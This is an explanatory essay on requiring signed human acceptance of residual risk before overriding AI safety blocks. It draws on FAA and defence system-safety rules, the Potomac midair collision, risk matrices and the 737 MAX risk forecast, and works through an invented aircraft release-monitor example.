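# Designing AI overrides around formal human acceptance of residual risk

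## Residual risk, formal acceptance and the two kinds of override

Formal risk acceptance is a signed, recorded decision by an authorised official to run a system despite a known remaining danger. Armed forces and aviation authorities include this step in their safety rules because precautions seldom remove a danger altogether. Engineers can redesign a fuel line, add a sensor and retrain the crew, and some chance of fire will still remain. Someone has to decide whether to fly with that risk, and the rules require a more senior official to make the decision when the risk is greater.

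AI systems now create similar decisions. A system may block a payment, a software change or an aircraft's departure, and a person may have the power to override the block. Whether it makes sense to require a signature for the override, as in aviation, depends on what the person would be signing for.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, defines the basic terms. A *hazard* is a condition or object, such as a leaking fuel pipe, that could cause or contribute to an incident or an aircraft accident. *Risk* combines the predicted *severity* of a hazard's effect, meaning how bad it would be, with its *likelihood*, meaning the chance of an effect that bad. One hazard can have several effects, so the analyst has to rate the severity and likelihood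 of each one separately. Leaking fuel, for example, may often stain a hangar floor and very rarely destroy an aircraft. The FAA's worst class of severity, "catastrophic", covers three or more deaths, or the loss of a crewed aircraft with at least one death. Officials commonly use a table called a risk matrix to combine severity and likelihood into a single level of risk.

*Residual risk* is the severity and likelihood of harm that remain once the chosen precautions are in place. It depends on which precautions an organisation chooses, so it is not necessarily the lowest risk achievable.

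The term is also unclear about time, because analysts predict residual risk before the precautions exist, and people may be exposed to the hazard before the precautions are finished. The US Department of Defense dropped the term from its system safety standard for this reason, according to Gill's 2012 conference talk, *MIL-STD-882E*. Defence policy requires an official to accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to a known hazard. The standard therefore separates *event risk*, which applies to a specified configuration of hardware and software during a particular event such as a flight test, from *target risk*, the level that the programme manager plans to reach. If an official accepts the target risk but the crew flies with the event risk, the official has accepted the wrong risk. Aviation still uses "residual risk", which does no harm as long as the precautions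 it assumes are working on the day.

An invented example illustrates these terms. An operator flies 20,000 flights a year. Before each departure, an AI system called the release monitor analyses data from the aircraft and holds the aircraft on the ground if the data suggest a fault. The monitor holds 400 flights a year, of which 20 have a real fault and the rest are false alarms. Flying with a real fault causes a fatal accident once in 1,000 flights. A manager may override a hold and let the aircraft go. The hazard is the fault in the aircraft, and the monitor, with its power to hold, is a precaution against it.

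### Accepting, approving, certifying, authorising

The FAA defines risk acceptance as the appropriate management official's decision to authorise an operation without additional mitigation for the time being. Several related decisions also end with a signature, and organisations can easily mistake them for risk acceptance.

A manager who approves a precaution agrees to put it in place as described. The FAA requires this approval before anyone accepts the risk, and notes that different managers may approve the precaution and accept the risk. At the invented operator, an engineering director might approve installing the release monitor. This would commit the director to providing a working monitor, but not to any decision about flying the aircraft it holds.

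Certification is a regulator's finding that a product meets a standard. According to the FAA, airlines and other providers own and control their operations, while the regulator works through rules, certificates and oversight. A certificate for the release monitor would not settle whether a particular held aircraft should leave. A regulator can still accept risk, and the FAA counts it as acceptance when its managers know of a risk and let a company they oversee carry on.

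Authorising an operation is harder to pull apart from accepting a risk, because the FAA defines the one by means of the other. The difference lies in what the signature is about. An authorisation concerns an activity, and an acceptance concerns a particular risk within it. Defence testing shows how they fit together. According to Gill, the programme manager's safety release for a test has to include acceptance of the risk from each hazard that the review has found. One release may therefore rest on a dozen acceptances. A release by someone who has never heard of the hazard rests on none, at least if acceptance requires knowledge, and the FAA does place acceptance at the point where management learns of the risk and decides to go on. (The signature is then mostly a record: where an existing operation continues, the agency treats the risk as accepted with or without one.)

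The official must also be able to withhold acceptance. The FAA states that its policy does not compel any official to accept a risk. In the defence procedure, a system's future users must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but Gill describes their concurrence as a recommendation that the accepting official is free to reject.

### Stopping and proceeding

In most writing on AI, "override" means that a human stops the machine. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes oversight of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, as the ability to monitor them in real time and override their actions where necessary. It also expresses doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will always work on them. This kind of override is an *override to stop*, in which a human halts or reverses what an AI system is doing. The manager in the example would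 make one by grounding an aircraft that the release monitor had cleared.

In an *override to proceed*, a human instead allows an action that an AI system or a safety limit has blocked, as when the manager releases an aircraft that the monitor has held.

Grounding a cleared aircraft adds a precaution, while releasing a held one removes a precaution just when it has given a warning. Since acceptance is a decision to operate without further mitigation, only the manager who releases the aircraft has accepted risk. The FAA also treats stopping as the alternative to acceptance. When the chief operating officer of its air traffic organisation learns of an existing high-risk hazard, that officer either approves the interim measures and accepts the associated risk, or requires the operation to stop. Stopping can sometimes add risk, since switching off an automated system halfway through a landing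 may be more dangerous than leaving it on. But requiring a signature in such cases would slow the person down when speed matters.

Formal acceptance is also relevant to continued use, for the same reason. The operator knows that the release monitor raises false alarms and must assume that it misses some faults. Keeping the monitor in service therefore means deciding to operate with those errors. A *standing acceptance* is one signature that covers the continued use of a system with its known errors. A *single-action acceptance* covers one override.

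Defence practice has a rough counterpart to this pair. Gill distinguishes acceptance before a test event, or a series of events in the same configuration, from acceptance before fielding, when a system enters regular service. Either acceptance covers only a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment, and a new one is needed if the risk rises. If that principle carries over to the release monitor, a standing acceptance does not cover overrides. Whoever signed for the monitor's routine use assumed that held aircraft would stay on the ground until a mechanic had looked at them. An override makes that assumption false, so the remaining risk differs from the one described in the signed document.

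AI agents already have something close to single-action acceptance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a common pattern on the major agent platforms in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The pause may be routine rather than prompted by a warning, so approval is not always an override to proceed. The Singapore Consensus also cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users both approved actions automatically and interrupted their agents more often than other users did. These users have in effect replaced repeated single-action acceptances with a standing one and rely on the override to stop, though probably few of them think of this as accepting a risk.

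### Many hands and rubber stamps

A signature accepting residual risk can fail because so many people are behind the decision that nobody is accountable for it, or because the one person who is accountable never really decided anything.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the classic account of *diffuse accountability* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he called it "the problem of many hands". His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) extends it to large organisations generally. So many people contribute in different ways to what an organisation does that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. Suppose a held aircraft flies and crashes. One engineer set the monitor's threshold, a planner put off an inspection, a dispatcher pressed for the release and a manager agreed to it, so each of them can blame the other three.

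Thompson argues that people are still responsible if their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, and that negligent ignorance is no excuse. He also rejects the plea that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excuses one person it excuses every other person in turn, and then nobody is responsible. He grants that the individual faults, added together, may be much smaller than the harm. His remedy is for an organisation to appoint particular people in advance to watch over its structure and correct its defects. They should be independent enough to resist pressure and know enough to foresee trouble. Thompson admits the irony that a problem of too many hands calls for additional ones, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". His overseers look after the design of an organisation and do not sign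 for single risks. Formal acceptance applies the same idea to a single decision by settling who will answer for it before anything goes wrong.

*Rubber-stamping* is approving without a judgement that could have gone the other way. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) contrasts oversight that improves decisions with "a merely procedural formality". The EDPS warns that authority to override is often nominal, because operators fear the consequences of contradicting a system that may turn out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations, with six possible actions in each. Those whose decision support system left them only one action felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed, and they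 did not assign more responsibility to the AI or its developer to make up for it.

The loss of the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 shows both failures together. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Mr Justice Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, discussed the loss in *Piper 25*, a speech on the website of the Judiciary of England and Wales. He blamed the complexity of the defence ministry's organisation and rules for diluting responsibility, so that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that it was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, although 40%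 of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or mitigated. The inquiry's findings, quoted in The Independent, said that the ministry's outside adviser, the company QinetiQ, had also signed the work off, despite failing to read the manufacturer's reports or check its work properly.

Requiring one named person to sign is the obvious remedy for diffuse accountability, but it can fail when that person has too much to sign. Before 2010, American mortgage companies had to provide sworn statements from individuals with personal knowledge of each foreclosure. They met this requirement by "robo-signing", which the Congressional Research Service, in *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Foreclosure Processes*, describes as having a few people sign a great many affidavits. According to an oversight panel of the US Congress, employees and contractors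 of major loan servicers testified that they had signed thousands of documents claiming knowledge they did not have. In an audit covered by Mortgage News Daily, in *OIG Audit*, one signer reported signing up to 10,000 a month. The volume probably did more damage than the naming requirement, but sending decisions to one person also increases the number that person must review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same decline among people who oversee AI agents, where repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. A manager who signs for all 400 holds at the invented operator, and finds nearly every one a false alarm, is already close to reviewing that way. If an aircraft then crashes, the manager may become what *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), borrowing a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone": the human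 who absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system.

Adding a second reviewer to prevent rubber-stamping can bring back the problem of many hands. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people check the decisions of an automated process in a simulated chemical plant. Those who worked alone fully checked about 112 of 144 decisions. Those who believed a crewmate was also checking fully checked about 85, and the two members of a pair together covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. Psychologists call this drop in individual effort *social loafing*. In two later experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the task found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, but the loss disappeared when they expected feedback on their individual performance.

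Loafing does not always cancel the benefit of a second person. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, yet the teams still found more targets than people working alone. A second signature on a release form is closest to this arrangement, since the second manager sees that a colleague has already agreed. Searching an image is simpler than weighing a risk under pressure to depart, so the study is only limited evidence about release decisions. It gives some reason to expect that the second manager will check less carefully but still add some protection.

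## Deciding which overrides need a signed acceptance

A designer who wants signatures on overrides first has to decide what happens when nobody signs. The request may arrive at night, or the manager may not want to sign. The aircraft will still either stay on the ground or leave, so the system has a default even if nobody chose it.

### The FAA's two defaults

The FAA has opposite defaults for new and existing operations. A planned change, such as a new procedure or piece of equipment, cannot proceed until a manager has signed to accept the risk that analysts predict for it. If someone finds a hazard in an operation that is already running, the operation can continue without a signature. Managers who learn of the risk and let the operation continue are considered to have accepted it, whether or not they have signed. This is called *implicit acceptance*. They should still sign a memo, but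 it is "for documentation/record purposes only".

Managers also implicitly accept risk while they wait for a remedy. If they order a new precaution without pausing the operation, the original risk remains until the precaution is in place. The FAA acknowledges that this often means living with more risk than it would have accepted at the outset.

There is a practical case for treating the two situations differently. Holding back a new procedure leaves things as they were, while suspending an existing operation whenever a signature is late could close a busy airspace. The rule also prevents managers from escaping responsibility by leaving the memo unsigned. But it gives them little reason to sign, since the operation continues either way and a signature only makes them easier to blame. The FAA attributes the unsigned risk to "management officials and/or the FAA", which may leave no individual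 accountable for it.

The policy is also unclear about when acceptance begins. In one paragraph, acceptance occurs when a safety risk assessment has informed management of the risk. A later paragraph omits the assessment and treats the risk as accepted once someone has identified the hazard and the operation continues. Elsewhere the FAA requires its offices to track hazards that are present in the airspace, probably high-risk and not yet accepted, a category that makes sense only if acceptance requires an assessment. Under that requirement, a manager who never commissions an assessment never accepts any risk. An organisation that borrows the rule for AI would do better to date acceptance from the first credible report of a fault, so that managers gain nothing by not commissioning an assessment.

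### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The airliner was descending to runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at that altitude over the bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river.

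The accident had several causes. The helicopter was flying too high, its crew had probably mistaken another aircraft for the airliner, and the tower controller was handling too much traffic. But the NTSB listed the route's placement first in its statement of probable cause, together with the FAA's failure to review the route and act on recommendations.

The FAA had plenty of evidence about the route. Radar data for October 2021 to December 2024 showed 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. On 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. A second radar system recorded helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 coming within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month on average between 2018 and early 2025. According to CBS News' *Near-daily warning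 signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows*, this happened 99 times in 2024, or about eight times a month, so the encounters may have been getting more frequent. Helicopters also exceeded the altitude limit at least once on 260 of 523 flights through the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site.

These counts somewhat overstate the danger, because radar data do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight and were deliberately keeping clear. The low rate of collision avoidance commands near the airport was no evidence that the crossing was safe. Airliners' collision avoidance systems commanded pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights there, against a national average of 21.7, but the systems suppress these commands below 900 feet during a descent, and an airliner bound for runway 33 crosses Route 4 well below that height.

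Much of the evidence went unused. Before the accident, the FAA had not used the second radar system to count close encounters or altitude violations. Another program flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data "any time", according to FlightGlobal.

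Several officials could have acted. The FAA's regional directors for airport traffic had to review helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any review of the Washington chart. After a near collision in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. Former members told the NTSB that the proposal had gone to the tower's manager. One knew of no formal response, and another recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity-of-government reasons. Investigators could not obtain the proposal or a reply in writing. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) described the group's efforts as largely informal.

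The group later asked for three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots of collision risk, including one where the aircraft eventually collided. The FAA's charting office refused because its specifications define hotspots in terms of movement on the ground. The refusal may have been correct under the charting rules, but nobody decided whether to accept the collision risk that the hotspots were meant to address.

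Whether the FAA had accepted the risk depends on which of its two paragraphs applies. If a risk is accepted once someone has identified the hazard and the operation continues, the FAA had accepted this one by 2013. If acceptance requires an assessment, it is doubtful that anyone accepted it, because the working group's members described a proposal to move the route, not a formal assessment of its risk. The current policy became mandatory about two months after the collision, so it serves here as a standard for comparison, not a rule that someone broke. The NTSB refers to risks "known to management", yet FAA officials acknowledged at its hearing that their air traffic organisation had missed the signs. These accounts can both be true if the people who knew about the crossing could not close it.

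The NTSB did not say in its statement of probable cause whether anyone had signed an acceptance of the risk. Most likely, the route stayed open for more than a decade because no official ever had to choose between changing it and signing for it. Under a rule that forced the choice, a manager might still have signed and left the route open, but would have had a strong personal reason to ask for the radar counts first.

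### Defaults for AI overrides

An override that stops an operation should not need a signature. The FAA lets its offices take immediate interim action against an existing risk before they have assessed it, and the same reasoning applies to a dispatcher who grounds an aircraft that the release monitor has cleared. A mistaken grounding usually causes a delay, and the dispatcher can write down the reason afterwards.

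An override to proceed is closer to a planned change, so the block should stand until someone signs. In software, an approval request that times out should count as a refusal, and the departure system should not release the aircraft until it has recorded a named person's decision. The agent platforms described in the Singapore Consensus already work roughly this way when an agent pauses before a consequential action.

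This default is burdensome for the invented operator because 380 of its 400 holds each year are false alarms. However, releasing a hold is not an override if a mechanic has inspected the aircraft and found it sound, because the inspection has resolved the monitor's warning. An auditor should check that the operator records these releases separately from overrides. Otherwise, a few hundred harmless releases can make a handful of real overrides hard to find.

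The FAA's default is least helpful when operation continues after a new fault is found. Suppose a mechanic discovers that the release monitor cannot detect one kind of fuel pump fault. The operator makes about 55 flights a day, so a month of indecision exposes more than 1,600 flights to a risk that nobody has signed for. The FAA requires a decision on whether continued operation is acceptable, and for how long. An AI operator can set a deadline for that decision. The mechanic's report opens a case, and a named manager has, say, 14 days to order a precaution, stop the affected flights or sign a new standing acceptance. If the manager does nothing, the operation moves to a safer mode that the operator has chosen in advance. The risk is still implicitly accepted while the manager decides, but for at most 14 days.

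A deadline is useful only if it has a defined starting point. The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard measure of when aircraft are "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or follow a trend. The NTSB recommended an objective definition. The operator of the release monitor could set the deadline to run from any confirmed fault that the monitor missed, or from any written warning from a mechanic or pilot. Including warnings matters because the controllers in Washington raised their concern years before anyone compiled the radar counts. If someone refuses to adopt a proposed precaution, the case should stay open unless that person has the authority to accept the risk and does so.

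Operators could also avoid the signature by changing the monitor. They might raise its threshold so that it holds 100 aircraft a year instead of 400, turn its holds into warnings that a dispatcher can dismiss, or switch it off. Switching it off removes a precaution from every flight, even though it looks like an override to stop because a human is halting an AI system. All of these are planned changes and should need a standing acceptance before they take effect.

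### Emergencies, speed and dangerous stops

The most obvious objection to requiring signatures is that an emergency leaves no time for them. A held aircraft might be the only way to get people away from a wildfire, and the risk of a fault might be much smaller than the risk of staying. It would be wrong to keep the aircraft grounded because a manager can't be reached. A workable rule lets the person on the spot release it after giving a name and a reason, with the written acceptance to follow. The later signature only records the decision, as it does for the FAA's existing hazards, so it cannot prevent a bad decision.

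For that reason the operator should list the qualifying emergencies in advance. The list should be short, because exceptions tend to grow. The Army allowed its helicopters to fly sensitive missions around Washington without broadcasting their position through the system that most other aircraft there must use. Its local procedures counted training flights to mission sites as sensitive, so the exception covered the helicopter's last flight, a pilot's annual evaluation. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcasts did not contribute to the collision, but the exception had still grown to cover a routine flight. An exception for "urgent" releases of held aircraft could easily expand in the same way.

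Some actions have to happen too fast for any human to approve. A footnote in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable, but the agency must still work out who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. The release monitor is this kind of mechanism when it places a hold.

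The footnote's reasoning does not extend to a system that automatically *lifts* blocks. If the operator installed a second AI system to release held aircraft within milliseconds, the speed would be convenient, but waiting for a manager would do no harm. In the rare cases where proceeding cannot wait, someone can sign in advance for the rule the system will follow and the limits on what it may do. Aviation already settles some urgent conflicts beforehand. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, trains its pilots to obey a collision avoidance command promptly even if it contradicts the controller.

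These advance decisions deserve at least as much scrutiny as single overrides because they apply every time. The 900-foot cutoff was one of them. Its designers had older technology and wanted to limit false alarms, which is also why an operator might raise the release monitor's threshold. About 20 seconds before the collision, the airliner's crew received a warning of nearby traffic, but the cutoff prevented the system from issuing a command to manoeuvre. When the NTSB simulated the accident with a newer system that could issue commands down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The cutoff may have been reasonable when engineers chose it, but someone needed to decide on it again as the technology improved.

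The objection that stopping can be dangerous is harder to answer. The NTSB proposed closing the dangerous stretch of Route 4 only while aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. It also asked the FAA for an alternative route, because police and medical helicopters needed a way through the area and investigators did not want to add to the controllers' workload. Runway 33 took about 7% of landings when the airport was operating northwards, so the restriction would have been fairly small. The FAA went further and removed the stretch from its charts three days later. Officials who say that an operation cannot stop may therefore be overlooking a partial stop, though it is easier to find one after an accident.

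The fallback for an AI system should be chosen before it is needed. Switching off the AI is not always safe. If the release monitor misses a kind of fuel pump fault, for example, switching it off would let every other kind of fault through as well. A better fallback is to keep the monitor running and have mechanics check the fuel pumps by hand. Sometimes there is no safe fallback, as when an automated landing is half complete. The official who signs for the system's routine use should consider such situations in advance, and the standing acceptance should state what the operator on duty may do in them.

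### A decision table

The table sorts overrides and related decisions by whether they remove a precaution and, if so, whether they remove it once or for continuing use.

| Decision | Release monitor example | Signature | If nobody signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override to stop | A dispatcher grounds a cleared aircraft | None; the dispatcher logs the reason afterwards | The aircraft stays on the ground |
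| Automatic safety action | The monitor places a hold | None for each hold; the standing acceptance for routine use covers them | The hold takes effect |
| Release after inspection | A mechanic finds a held aircraft sound | No risk acceptance; the mechanic records the inspection | The hold stands until the mechanic records a result |
| Override to proceed | A manager releases a held aircraft without an inspection | Single-action acceptance before departure | The hold stands |
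| Override to proceed in a listed emergency | A crew takes a held aircraft to evacuate people from a wildfire | Single-action acceptance, spoken at the time and written afterwards | The crew may leave after stating a name and reason; a missing written record prompts an inquiry |
| Routine use with known errors | The monitor screens every departure | Standing acceptance before entry into service | The operator keeps its existing inspections |
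| Continued use after a newly found fault | The monitor cannot detect one kind of fuel pump fault | New standing acceptance by a fixed date | Mechanics check the pumps by hand, or the affected flights stop |
| Weakening or removing a safeguard | The operator raises the threshold or switches the monitor off | Standing acceptance before the change | The old setting remains |
| Automatic override to proceed | A second AI system lifts holds | Standing acceptance of the rule and its limits | The second system cannot lift holds |

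## Rating the risk that an override leaves

Before a manager signs to release a held aircraft, someone has to rate the risk, because the rating determines whether the manager is senior enough to sign. The rater has to decide whether the likelihood should cover one flight, a year of flights or the whole life of the system, which is harder than looking up a severity and a likelihood in a risk matrix.

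### The defence matrix

American defence programmes use the matrix in the Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, an amended edition from September 2023, as current.

Under the 2012 text, the analyst first chooses a severity category. A *catastrophic* mishap could kill someone or leave them permanently and totally disabled, cause significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A *critical* one could cause permanent partial disability, hospitalize at least three people, or cost at least $1 million. A *marginal* one could injure someone badly enough that they miss a day's work, or cost at least $100,000. Any less severe mishap is *negligible*.

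The analyst then chooses a probability level, and the matrix gives one of four risk levels.

| Probability level | Chance of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
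| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

There is also a sixth level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can earn it.

The numerical bands come from an appendix that offers guidance only. A programme may define its own bands if it documents them, and may adapt the matrix with formal approval. Under the standard, measured rates are preferable where representative data exist. Otherwise the analyst relies on verbal descriptions, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for the occasional level.

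The standard also ranks precautions by how well they work. The most effective is removing the hazard, followed by changing the design, adding a device that interrupts the accident, adding a warning, and finally relying on procedures and training. The release monitor is an interrupting device as long as its holds keep aircraft on the ground. If managers override every hold, it is only a warning, and the operator can no longer claim the lower risk that a working hold provides.

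### One override or four hundred

With 20 real faults in 400 holds a year, a held aircraft at the invented operator has a 0.05 chance of being faulty, and a faulty one has a 0.001 chance of a fatal accident on each flight. If a manager releases one held aircraft without an inspection, the chance of a fatal accident is

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

A fatal accident is catastrophic and one in 20,000 is in the remote band, so the risk is Serious.

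If managers override every hold, they should expect 400 × 0.00005 = 0.02 accidents a year, or 0.4 over 20 years. The chance of at least one accident in 20 years is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^8,000, or about 33%. The yearly figure is in the probable band and the 20-year figure is in the frequent band, and the risk is High in both cases.

The two calculations cover the same aircraft and faults but use different *units of exposure*, the amount of activity over which the analyst counts accidents. An operator that rates each release separately will produce 8,000 Serious ratings in 20 years and no High ones. Yet about 20 overrides together bring the expected number of accidents to 0.001, where High begins. At 400 overrides a year, managers would reach that total in under three weeks.

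The standard does not specify a unit for measuring risk. Its appendix suggests several, including the life of one item, flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and years of service. An operator could even average the risk over all 20,000 of its flights, including those the monitor never held.

| Unit of exposure | Expected fatal accidents | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One override | 0.00005 | Remote | Serious |
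| A year of overriding every hold | 0.02 | Probable | High |
| Twenty years of overriding every hold | 0.4 | Frequent | High |
| An average flight, held or not | 0.000001 | Remote, at the lower limit | Serious |

The last row is the easiest to abuse. One extra flight a year would push the average below one in a million and lower the rating to Medium without making the overrides any less dangerous.

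The FAA gives a good reason to reject this average. It recommends counting flights instead of hours for the risk that landing gear collapses in a hard landing, because time in the air doesn't affect that risk. Similarly, an override adds risk only when a manager releases a held aircraft, so flights that the monitor cleared do not belong in the count.

For a single-action acceptance, the analyst should rate the risk of one release. For a standing acceptance, the analyst should rate the risk of the practice over a year or over the system's life. If an operator overrides regularly but accepts the risk only one flight at a time, an official too junior to accept the whole risk can accept it in pieces.

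A safety review in the hearing record of the US House Transportation Committee reproduces a Boeing rule that used both units. A condition counted as an aircraft safety issue if it made the chance of a catastrophe higher than one in 10 million per flight. It also counted if that chance was above one in a billion per flight and the chance of a catastrophe over the fleet's remaining life was at least 10%. The invented overrides would count on both grounds, since one in 20,000 is 500 times the higher per-flight limit and the 20-year chance of 33% is above the 10% limit. An AI operator could copy the rule's structure and choose its own numbers.

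### The FAA's flight-hour scale

The FAA rates likelihood per flight hour, on a scale designed for much rarer events. Its top level, "frequent", starts at one in 100,000 flight hours. Its bottom level covers anything rarer than one in 10 billion, and each level in between spans a factor of ten. The FAA also converts these rates to calendar time for an activity that totals 10 million flight hours a year, in which a "remote" event would happen between once a year and once every ten years.

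The same words therefore mean different things in the two systems. In the defence appendix, "remote" can mean from one in a million to one in a thousand. For the FAA, it means between one in 100 million and one in 10 million flight hours. The severity scales also differ. An accident that kills one person and leaves the aircraft repairable is "catastrophic" in the defence standard but "hazardous", one class lower, for the FAA.

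To rate the invented override on the FAA's scale, the analyst has to convert flights to hours. The FAA puts the average US airline flight at about two hours, which gives 0.000025 fatal accidents per flight hour for a released aircraft, a rate the FAA classes as "frequent". If the accident kills at least three people, the risk falls in the worst cell of the FAA's matrix, so even a single override is High. On the defence matrix, it was Serious.

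Much of this disagreement comes from the matrices' different purposes. The FAA derived the boundaries of its commercial matrix from airline accident records, and a flight far more dangerous than a normal airline flight should get a bad rating. The defence matrix also has to cover explosives and missile firings. An operator that borrows a matrix needs its unit and definitions too, or readers will interpret "remote" in whatever sense they are used to.

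### Objections to risk matrices

Critics of risk matrices object that the bands are too wide to guide decisions. Suppose the release monitor holds two aircraft, and a manager is 99% sure that one has a real fault but puts the chance for the other at 0.1%. The accident risks are about one in 1,000 and one in a million. Both are in the remote band, so a nearly certain fault and a nearly certain false alarm get the same Serious rating.

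Wide bands can also hide improvement. If managers became good at recognising false alarms and overrode only 100 holds a year, one of which had a real fault, the expected number of accidents would fall twentyfold, from 0.02 a year to 0.001, but the yearly rating would still be High.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. A $10 million loss with a one in a million chance is catastrophic and remote, so it is rated Serious. A $9 million loss with a nine in 10,000 chance is critical and remote, so it is rated Medium, even though its expected loss is $8,100 and that of the Serious risk is $10. Officials can reasonably worry more about catastrophes than expected loss suggests. That would justify treating a crash differently from a dented wing, but it would hardly justify treating a $10 million loss differently from a $9 million one.

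The defence matrix puts one death and 200 deaths in the same worst category. This matters for any AI system whose mistakes could affect many people at once, because the matrix would rate a very large accident no higher than a much smaller one.

Finally, analysts can lower a rating by dividing a hazard into parts. If the faults behind the holds came in 25 equally dangerous kinds, an analyst could list each kind as a separate hazard with 0.0008 expected accidents a year. Each would be rated Serious, even though together they are High. The FAA says that when a risk falls near a boundary, its analysts should consider adding the probabilities of all effects at least as severe as the one they are rating. This is only a partial remedy, because it combines the effects of a single hazard and does not recombine hazards that an analyst has listed separately.

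Defenders of risk matrices usually argue that matrices send decisions to the right official and were never meant to replace a calculation. The FAA describes its matrix as an aid to communication between offices and lets those offices use other methods internally. It also plots likelihood on a continuous scale, so an official can see whether a risk is near the top or bottom of its band. A group looking for a possible replacement for the defence standard listed ten essential requirements in slides from a National Defense Industrial Association conference (NDIA, 2023). One was that a replacement be compatible with a risk matrix and require formal risk acceptance. NDIA slides from the following year still listed revising, replacing and cancelling the standard as options.

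The defence is partly fair, since an organisation with hundreds of hazards needs a quick way to sort them. But a person who has to sign for an override needs more than the colour of a cell in a risk matrix. The request should show the risk level together with the estimated chance of an accident, the unit of exposure and the source of each number.

### The Boeing 737 MAX forecast

Rating risk numerically does not guarantee a better decision. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had an alarming numerical forecast.

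The aircraft belonged to the Indonesian airline Lion Air and crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. About a week later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle the problem. It also concluded that Boeing would have to redesign the software. It still had to decide whether other aircraft of the same model could keep flying in the meantime.

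FAA analysts used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates the probability of each step in a chain of events from an initial fault to a possible accident. They allowed for the emergency directive and assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS activated wrongly. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, they forecast that if Boeing did not fix the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, with over 2,900 deaths.

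The committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years, which means about one crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports the forecast as 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, or one every three years. It also quotes the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, as saying that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

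The analysts presented their work to a review board in Seattle on 11 December 2018. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing everyone on board.

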